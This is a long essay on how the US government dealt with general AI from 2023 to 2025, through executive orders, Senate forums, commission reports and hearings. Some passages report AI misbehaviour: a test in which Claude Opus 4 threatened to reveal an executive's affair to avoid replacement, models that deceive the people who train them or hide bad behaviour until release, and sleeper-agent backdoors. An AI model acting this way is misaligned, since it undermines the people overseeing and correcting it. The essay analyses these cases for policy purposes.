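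This approach avoided the difficulties officials had faced since 2016, because nobody had to decide whether a model was as capable as a person or predict when one would be. A model had to pose a serious risk to qualify, but it did not need a person's range of abilities. One that was poor at most human work could qualify if it was good at deceiving its supervisors.

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report on such models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could help with biological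 weapons or software attacks, influence real or virtual events, or achieve "self-replication or propagation". In May, Altman had recommended testing models for self-replication.

Officials could not know what a model would do before it was trained, so the order also set a temporary threshold based on computing power. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations.

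In May, Altman had described computing power as the easier but less accurate measure. A developer with a more efficient method could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and a harmless model might exceed it. The order addressed this by directing the Commerce Secretary to update the conditions regularly.

These rules only required companies to inform the government. The witnesses had asked for licences and for tests that a model must pass, but under the order a company that reported a model capable of evading oversight could still release it. Most of the order was about other subjects, including fraud, discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI, but it was the first time a President had required companies to tell the government about a danger associated with general AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

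### The closed forums

While the White House was writing the order, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, began holding private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. He organised nine between September and December 2023 with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich. Young had co-sponsored the 2017 bill that would have defined general AI in law. Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg attended the opening session, along with union and civil rights leaders. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. Hawley stayed away and objected that Congress was taking advice from monopolists behind closed doors.

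The eighth forum, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended, as did researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and the head of MIRI. Schumer also invited sceptics, including Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who thought the fear of extinction was overblown, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's current effects on people. The forums were not hearings, and no committee printed a transcript. Participants' published statements are therefore good evidence of what they wanted senators to hear, but not of how senators responded.

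### The case for present harms first

Montgomery had warned Congress in May that a long effort to create an agency would delay action on "real risks right now" and let companies escape responsibility for harm they were already causing. She argued that firms using AI to discriminate in hiring were breaking existing law, and that regulators could act at once. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. Hirono doubted that rules for particular uses could cover a general-purpose tool, since the same model might write a joke or help with election fraud. IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses, so it also had less to lose than OpenAI from rules on consumer chatbots.

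Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, wanted senators to remember the AI that people already used without noticing, and pointed out that most research on fairness had looked only at English. Outside Congress, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper about the dangers of language models had answered the March letter. They argued that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and copying other people's work. Critics made this charge more often in the autumn, after reporters found that donors worried about catastrophic AI had paid for advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Researchers later tested the charge by analysing the hearings.

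The witnesses who warned of extinction mostly refused to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. Russell spent several pages on bias, manipulation, disinformation and jobs before he reached the loss of control, and his proposed rule against defamation was meant to protect people immediately. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, gave the Future of Life Institute's view that advanced systems could worsen discrimination and disinformation as well as bring existential risks. The two agendas overlap, because testing and public access to information help with both, but they compete for officials' time and for space in bills. For example, a licence for the few companies that train the largest models would do little for someone whose landlord used a biased screening program.

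Rules about present harms fared no better in Congress that year. In June, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, did not protect AI companies. All three witnesses at the May hearing had supported holding companies liable for harm. In December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, who had chaired the 2016 hearing on AI, objected, and it went no further.

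## 2024: a Senate roadmap, former insiders and a call for a Manhattan Project

In March 2024, a firm working for the State Department urged the government to restrain the companies trying to build AGI. Later that year, a group of senators acknowledged that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI was, and two former OpenAI insiders told a hearing that some people in the industry expected it within 20 years, and possibly within three. In November, a congressional commission urged the government to pay companies to build AGI faster. Congress enacted neither the firm's proposal nor the commission's.

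### The State Department's Action Plan

According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI in late 2022, when it was a four-person firm founded the year before to write reports and brief officials on AI safety. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, wrote the report with a colleague, Mark Beall. VentureBeat dates the start of the work to October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the department's interest predated the public excitement of 2023.

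*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) dealt with the dangers of people turning advanced AI into weapons and of people losing control of it. Its first page states that the views are not those of the State Department or the government. The document is evidence that a federal department paid for advice about losing control of AI, but not that anyone there accepted it.

The authors proposed four stages, which Claims Journal (2024) summarised:

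- The government imposes interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI.
- Officials use the time gained to set up basic oversight and build up their own expertise.
- Congress creates a legal regime with a new regulatory agency.
- The United States extends the regime to other countries.

The title refers to using several overlapping controls, which can protect people even if one fails. The most drastic proposal was to ban training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Under President Biden's 2023 order, a developer that crossed such a threshold only had to report it.

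Gladstone based the plan on conversations with more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud companies, safety organisations, and formal and informal contacts at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff could say things in private that their employers would not let them say in public. But people who already worried about AI were probably more willing to talk to a firm that studied its dangers, and readers could not check what unnamed contacts had said. According to GZERO Media, Gladstone asked people which risks kept them up at night. The answers were poor evidence of how likely those risks were, so the plan gave Congress a weak basis for a step as severe as banning some training runs.

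### The Romney framework

A month later, on 16 April, the Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and the independent Angus King of Maine wrote to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group about a narrower set of dangers. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from King's office, presented their proposal as the first framework in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI.

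The senators wanted federal oversight of the hardware, development and release of frontier models to make developers guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. According to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the rules would apply only to the very largest models, which nobody had built yet. An agency or coordinating body would supervise the safeguards and review them regularly. The senators did not need to define AGI, because they were concerned with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

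All four threats are forms of misuse. Romney spoke of risks to "our humanity at large", but a developer could have met every requirement with a model that resisted being shut down. Biden's order had at least listed evading human control among the abilities that made a model dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian group that had written to the White House about superintelligence in 2016, pointed out the gap in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It praised the senators for addressing extreme risks directly, and argued that highly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them meant well.

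On 19 December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the safeguards on frontier models. The bill died when the Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

### The Senate roadmap

The four senators who had organised the closed forums of 2023 (Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young) published their conclusions on 15 May 2024. Their Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group called the 31-page document a roadmap for Senate committees, which would have to write any laws. Its largest request was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, a figure the senators took from the National Security Commission on AI.

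In the introduction, the senators listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had brought them together, but they did not use the phrase in their recommendations. They discussed AGI in the chapter on national security, not the one on safeguarding against AI risks, and made two requests about it.

The first concerned other countries. The senators acknowledged that US intelligence agencies were already monitoring adversaries' AI, including AGI, and asked committees to consider legislation to strengthen and continue this work. They treated AGI as something a rival might get, six months before the commission on China recommended racing to develop it.

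The second request concerned AGI itself. The senators recognised "significant" uncertainty about whether general-purpose systems would achieve AGI, and found no widespread agreement on its definition or on the threshold for reaching it. They asked committees to:

- define AGI better, in consultation with experts;
- describe both how likely it was and how large its risks would be;
- develop a policy framework based on that analysis.

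In 2016 the White House had defined general AI and concluded that long-term fears should have little effect on policy. The senators were less sure of the definition but more open to the possibility that general AI was dangerous. They sensibly separated a risk's likelihood from its magnitude, because an unlikely event can still justify precautions if it would be bad enough. However, they named no committee to do the work and set no deadline.

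Other parts of the roadmap might have mattered more for AGI than the passages that named it, and committees could act on them without settling what AGI means. The senators favoured regularly updated rules based on what a system can do, and wanted a framework for deciding when the government should require tests before release. They also asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons data.

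*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes mostly critical reactions to the roadmap, though some people, including IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised it. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) notes complaints about its focus on innovation and its lack of detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) offered committees recommendations, including testing and licensing under a heading on AGI. The institute feared that leaving everything to committees would cause delay, and Congress passed no law that year requiring developers to test frontier models.

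### What the insiders told the Senate

On 17 September the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Sam Altman in 2023 heard from people who had left the big AI companies. In his opening statement, printed in Hendrix (2024), *Transcript*, Richard Blumenthal said the idea that AGI might be at least as smart as people in 10 or 20 years was "very far from science fiction". He said the latest prediction was one to three years, and that such a system could deceive and manipulate people. Sixteen months earlier, he had suggested that Altman might have meant jobs when he warned about humanity's survival.

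Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told senators that the largest gap between public and insider views of AI was about AGI. Outsiders tended to see it as science fiction or marketing, she said, but for scientists and engineers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies it was "an entirely serious goal". Many of them thought they could reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three.

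Toner defined AGI as AI roughly as smart as a human, and thought that arguments over definitions often derailed policy discussions. She thought it mattered more that companies were spending billions of dollars to build machines that could do a growing share of human tasks, and seemed to be making progress. This was a good answer to the difficulty the working group had raised in May, because a government can require developers to disclose their safety tests without deciding which of their systems, if any, is an AGI.

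Her evidence for the forecasts was second-hand. It came from her relationships across the industry, and she did not say how many people held each view. The range of one to 20 years also covers very different situations, and she told senators that she did not know how long they had. Her claim that the companies were serious is much better supported, because it does not depend on their being right. She quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. She contrasted such estimates with the companies' behaviour, saying that at some of them launch dates determined how much safety work staff could do.

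Toner gave two examples when Blumenthal pressed her. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve new uses of OpenAI's models, but Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had also launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and people inside OpenAI had worried that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments. Josh Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said that depended on how fast its research advanced. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were correct, and was somewhat less concerned if they were not.

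William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years on a team that studied how to understand and control AI systems. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, used OpenAI's definition of AGI and thought it plausible that someone could build it "in as little as three years". Part of his reason was that OpenAI had just announced a model, o1, that could win a gold medal in an international computer science competition he had spent years training for at school. OpenAI's earlier models had failed to qualify. A contest with clear answers is a much easier test than most jobs, and Saunders partly conceded this when he said that significant gaps remained.

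Saunders explained why he thought nobody knew how to control an AGI. People train current systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing. A more capable system might learn to manipulate the people who give the rewards, or to hide bad behaviour until after its release. OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment" team to solve this, but the team no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

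He also said that for long periods at OpenAI, weak security would have allowed him and hundreds of other engineers to steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This point was useful to both sides of the argument, since people who want America to win a race to AGI have just as much reason to stop China from stealing it.

Both witnesses asked Congress for more transparency, outside testing or audits, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. Saunders attached a letter in which he and other current and former employees described how broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking publicly. Toner also wanted the government to prepare stricter oversight to introduce as AI became more capable. Neither asked for a halt to AI development, and most of their proposals would have been useful even if AGI were decades away.

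The other witnesses concentrated on present harms. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, worried most about faked images and voices in elections, and told senators that effective laws needed "shalls rather than mays". Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher and a co-author of the 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, said developers did not understand how training data shaped a model's output, as if they were baking without a recipe. In the first round of questions, John Kennedy asked about telling consumers when they are dealing with a robot, and Amy Klobuchar asked about journalists' pay and fake election videos.

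Dick Durbin asked whether the government could regulate AI without nearly as much expertise as the companies had. He said the government had inspired, funded and staffed the Manhattan Project, while quantum technology appeared to be all private, with regulators on the outside, and he wondered where AI stood. Two months later, a commission proposed the Manhattan Project as a model for building AGI rather than regulating it.

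### A race to general AI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The commission is permanent and reports every year. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which they submitted on 19 November 2024 with 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

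The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half is close to the White House's 2016 definition, but the second describes superintelligence, a much higher bar. The government could therefore have declared the race won much earlier under the first half than under the second, which might never be met. The two goals also carry different risks, because a system that outthinks every expert would be much harder to control than one that matches an average worker.

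The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Without a long contract, a company may not want to build an expensive data centre for a customer whose budget Congress could cut the following year. The commissioners also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give items that the AI industry needs a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The Pentagon normally reserves the rating for programmes such as nuclear missiles and submarines. The priority system is based on the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had also used to make AI companies report on dangerous models.

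The recommendation had no budget, and the commission gave no specific investment strategy, as Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters. The recommendation also included no measures for testing or controlling an AGI, and did not settle who would own it. The army ran the original Manhattan Project and the government owned the bombs, although private firms did much of the work. Companies that built an AGI under contract, however, might expect to keep it and sell its services.

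Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had raised the idea. He had worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years, most recently as national security adviser to Schumer, who led the group behind the roadmap. He also advises AI, defence and investment firms, according to his U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography. People in Silicon Valley had already discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)*, which the Harris brothers of Gladstone wrote after their plan for the State Department. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay predicting that the government would have to take charge of AGI.

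### Was China racing?

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* describes the result: only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

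*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes China as advancing rapidly in AI but with "mixed success". The commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. It also described large Chinese subsidies, military uses of AI, and a 2017 plan to lead the world in the technology by 2030. This is good evidence that China wanted to be the strongest country in AI, but a country could want that without trying to build a machine that surpasses people at everything.

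Lovely also showed that the commissioners' staff had confused ChatGPT with the models behind it and had called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes are embarrassing in a document proposing a national AI programme, but they do not show that its judgment about China was wrong. He also argued that the 2017 plan's targets for the size of China's AI industry implied ordinary growth, not a revolution, but a plan that old is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted after ChatGPT was released.

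Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. In fact the Soviets had four and the United States had dozens. The parallel is imperfect, because the commissioners did not say that China was ahead. Lovely said that nobody had shown China was racing, but he did not claim that it wasn't.

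The commissioners may have had more evidence than the public text contains, because they received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex. They also left out some public evidence in their favour. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already said that general AI was its goal. However, a company's goal is not a government programme, and American companies had the same goal without a Manhattan Project.

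Kuiken told a hearing on the report that if China got AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times (2024)). He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. His argument therefore did not depend on showing that China was racing. It was a precautionary argument, like the one Stuart Russell made about extinction in 2023. But it has a weakness that Russell's did not, because an American crash programme could persuade China to start its own, whereas preparing for an accident does not make the accident more likely.

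It also assumes that the first country to get AGI could keep it under control. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control, Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than China's, and that people would have to confront risks along the way. His reply addressed who should have AGI, but the people who warned of losing control doubted that anyone could have it safely. Toner had told the Senate in September that people used competition with China as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She thought China was far from overtaking the United States, partly because of its weak economy and American limits on chip exports.

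In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones despite those limits. Kuiken had been right that Americans could be surprised, and the gap was narrower than Toner had suggested. The release did not show what the Chinese government was trying to build.

The commission later published *Two Loops*, a paper by one of its policy analysts that casts doubt on Helberg's claim. Luong (2026) explains that the Chinese term for "general AI" in official documents means broadly capable AI, not specifically AI with human-level intelligence. Chinese policy emphasizes using such systems in factories and other industries. Luong describes the strategy as a bet on widespread adoption instead of "a single breakthrough model", and leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips. Some of this policy dates from after 2024, so the paper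 cannot prove what Chinese leaders intended when the commissioners voted, though Luong traces the policy's aims back to the 2017 plan. The paper repeats the commission's two-part definition of AGI unchanged.

Luong also cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China is $98 billion. American firms were therefore outspending Chinese ones several times over without the programme the commission had proposed.

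### What Congress did with the recommendation

By February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials of the new Trump administration. Axios reported that Congress was mostly occupied with the budget, but that work on specific legislation was expected to pick up. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he was not worried that the administration had moved away from regulating AI, and would be more concerned if the country were complacent while China surged ahead. In May Kuiken was still making the case, telling an audience in Washington to assume that China's best AI was "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times (2025)).

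Congress did not create the programme that year. In the defence policy law of December 2025, it gave the Pentagon the smaller task of setting up a committee to study general AI.

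## 2025: the race with China and a Pentagon committee on general AI

In 2025 the Trump administration left general AI out of its main AI policy documents, which focused on American dominance, but Congress took up the idea. In June a House committee spent part of a hearing on China discussing whether people might lose control of AI. In September two senators proposed mandatory government testing for the largest models. In December Congress added the term "artificial general intelligence" to the annual defence law as a subject for the Pentagon to study.

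### Dominance as policy

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, later quoted that sentence at the start of its AI strategy. The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to look for anything done under Biden's order that hindered the new policy. It used the existing legal definition of AI and did not mention AGI or loss of control. By then the government had also lost its basis for requiring companies to report models that might evade human oversight.

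Officials published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July, with more than 90 recommendations for speeding up innovation, building data centres and power supplies, and exporting American AI to allies. The introduction compared AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening at once, which is close to what Open Philanthropy had meant by transformative AI. But the plan did not forecast machines as capable as people, and it did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

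America's AI Action Plan treated part of the control problem as a matter of military reliability. It said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. It recommended a Pentagon research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a renamed version of the safety institute set up under Biden, to test frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are mostly forms of misuse. The plan therefore supported research relevant to losing control of an AGI, but did not say that the government was worried about that happening.

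### The hearing of 25 June

Four weeks before the plan came out, the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on "why U.S. AI must lead". The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, described a new Cold War and asked for tighter controls on chips, but did not mention AGI. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that AGI came up a few minutes later, when Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip.

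Krishnamoorthi introduced the clip as a scene from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight "a rogue AI army" that has escaped their control. He called the army a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". The White House definition of 2016 had covered only a system's capability. His definition also required independent action, which made the possibility of losing control part of the idea and excluded a system that could answer any question as well as a person but only when asked.

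He also said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, and offered no more evidence than the commission on China had in 2024. But he argued that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to follow the laws that apply to people. The blogger thezvi agreed with the aim in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, but pointed out that nobody knew how to ensure either.

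Two of the three witnesses supported him. Mark Beall, who had co-written Gladstone's plan for the State Department, now ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told members that the United States was in two races, the familiar one with China for economic and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because whichever country built such a system might be unable to control it.

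Beall separated the races, so he could take a hard line on China and still propose talks with it. He wanted to stop China from buying, stealing or downloading American technology, and cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips there in 2024. He also asked for a classified government programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted the US to open a narrow dialogue with Beijing about limits that each side could verify.

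Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, avoided the term AGI. He spoke of "powerful AI", which he asked members to picture as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and thought companies could build it by late 2026 or early 2027. As evidence about control, he cited an experiment in which Anthropic asked its Claude Opus 4 model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave the model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair.

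Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, that Anthropic had produced the behaviour in an extreme situation, and that nobody had seen it in real use. The result is fair evidence that a model can take harmful steps its developer never asked for, but it does not show how often this would happen outside a scenario built to provoke it. Clark still drew a conclusion about China: "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The experiment could not support either claim, because it tested an American model and did not compare how the two countries handle such faults.

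The third witness, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, worried much more about going too slowly. He thought the United States could fail by taking "counsel of our fears" or by letting China keep taking American ideas.

### Dunn, Moran and Tokuda

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should worry that his own computer might use his banking data against him. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. His answer explained how Congress would learn of a danger, but not why the danger would stay small. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn told him a few minutes later.

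In between, Dunn had asked whether Chinese models could behave well for six months and then change. Clark described Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models trained to act normally until they meet a trigger word. He estimated that checking one outside model for this would take an Anthropic team a month. Planting such behaviour is sabotage, which is a different danger from a system developing aims of its own. The exchange blurred the two, and both became reasons to distrust Chinese software.

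Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the United States could use AI systems' ability to carry out their own research and development while keeping it from China. He understood that AI systems would soon have this ability and might solve problems in ways that people could not control. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor, so the safety work had to come first.

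Moran then asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said it was "an AGI-level system" that could take control of its own destiny and build its successors, and he wanted government testers involved at that point. Moran agreed. His question was about China, but an American company could cross that line first.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and on who should pay for new power supplies. She then called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and AGI a precursor to it, and said developers were still struggling to manage much simpler systems. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI, with consequences for everyone, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she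 asked for written answers.

Tokuda's question differed from the rest of the hearing because it treated a Chinese accident and an American one as the same problem. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, came close to this view when he proposed an international agreement on the most extreme uses of AI, modelled on the Geneva Conventions. Mahnken replied that the world was very far from such an agreement. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, instead described a race to superintelligence and wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project, a comparison the commission on China had made in 2024. Clark thought the comparison only partly fitted, because private companies had built the most advanced AI.

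The hearing turned to loss of control partly because the evidence had changed. In 2023 witnesses had warned senators about machines that might deceive people. By June 2025 published tests had shown models doing so, and members of both parties had read about them. Beall's framing of two races also helped, since it let members ask about control without appearing to doubt that America should win, but it led many answers back to chips. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Senators heard a fuller argument about extinction from Stuart Russell in July 2023, but few of them pursued it. The June hearing stood out for how many of the questions came from the members themselves.

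The hearing produced less on what Congress should require. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that safety and speed were in conflict. Clark compared AI with cars, which sell better because they have airbags and seat belts. The comparison works for faults that buyers notice, such as unreliable answers, but less well for a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about mandatory outside checks for high-risk AI, Clark said it was too early for them because the government and industry first had to agree on tests. He hoped to have those tests within a year. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive had asked senators to require safety tests before release. Clark now predicted an extraordinary technology in about 18 months but advised Congress to wait before making any test compulsory.

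### The hearing of 17 September

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on the future of AI that September. The topic left more room to discuss AGI than the June hearing had, but members said little about it. According to the printed record, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), Mace began by saying that some experts expected "artificial general intelligence or the singularity" within a few years, while others thought it decades away, if possible at all.

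Mace was treating two ideas as one. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained that the technological singularity is the point when AI systems can build their own successors and nobody can predict what follows. He thought 2026, a date Mace attributed to Elon Musk, was "pretty aggressive", but he expected something like the singularity within the decade. A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, attributed the 2026 prediction to Hammond.

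Hammond leaned towards 2029 for human-level AI. He had taken the date as a boy from Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and now thought current trends supported it. METR, which tests AI models, had found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete work that took human engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes, so after two more doublings, or 8 to 14 months, agents could complete tasks that take a full working day. The arithmetic is right, but software tasks are easier to check than most work, and Hammond himself expected abilities to remain uneven for several years. He also cited as evidence the June forecast by Clark, another witness.

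When Mace asked Hammond for his biggest concern, he answered "that we lose control in some manner", either of the systems themselves or of their spread to people whom institutions could not restrain. Mace responded to the second possibility by talking about hackers. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, invited by the Democrats, was "far more skeptical of AGI" and of existential threats because too little was known. She wanted audits, privacy law and protection against voice-cloning scams. She also complained that the administration's Action Plan would push consumer protection aside by making China the main concern. Hammond praised the plan for prioritizing research on control.

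Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out the classic statement of the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good concluded that the first machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention people ever need to make. Burlison stopped before the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Burlison asked about self-improving AI and then compared AI to the tractor.

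The rest of the hearing was mostly about jobs, electricity and chips. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had met computing graduates at a job fair who could not find work, and members were more interested in this than in a singularity. No one from a laboratory testified, and no one described an experiment like Anthropic's. The contrast with June suggests that members were most willing to discuss loss of control when they had a concrete incident to ask about. However, two hearings are a small sample, and the witnesses were also very different.

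### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers in 2023, introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would have to take part before releasing it and, on request, hand over its code, training data and the model itself. The penalty for releasing a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day.

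The department would run classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, and give the developer a formal report. It would assess the risk of weaponisation by an enemy, attacks on infrastructure, damage to civil liberties and the labour market, and loss of control. The bill defined loss of control so broadly that it could include a system merely behaving contrary to its instructions. Chatbots often do this, for example by ignoring a word limit, so officials would have had to decide which departures mattered.

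Hawley and Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily acquire, all of these features:

- it can work independently for long periods in open-ended settings, in pursuit of broad goals;
- it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

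Despite the name, a system would only have to equal people at most tasks to meet the definition's capability requirement, so the senators were describing an AGI that acts on its own and can modify itself. A system that could not alter its own workings would fall outside the definition, even if it outthought every scientist.

Computing power, not the definition, would have decided whose models the department tested. The definition governed what officials had to study for Congress: whether AI might reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, and what could be done about it. The options they had to consider included nationalisation to prevent or manage superintelligence.

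The bill was strict, but it set no score that a model had to reach. A company that took part and received an alarming report could still release its model, unless Congress acted on the permanent rules that the department had to propose within about a year. The bill was stronger than Biden's order, which had required only reports, but weaker than the licences proposed in 2023. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and Congress did not pass it that year.

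### From Rounds's bill to Section 1535

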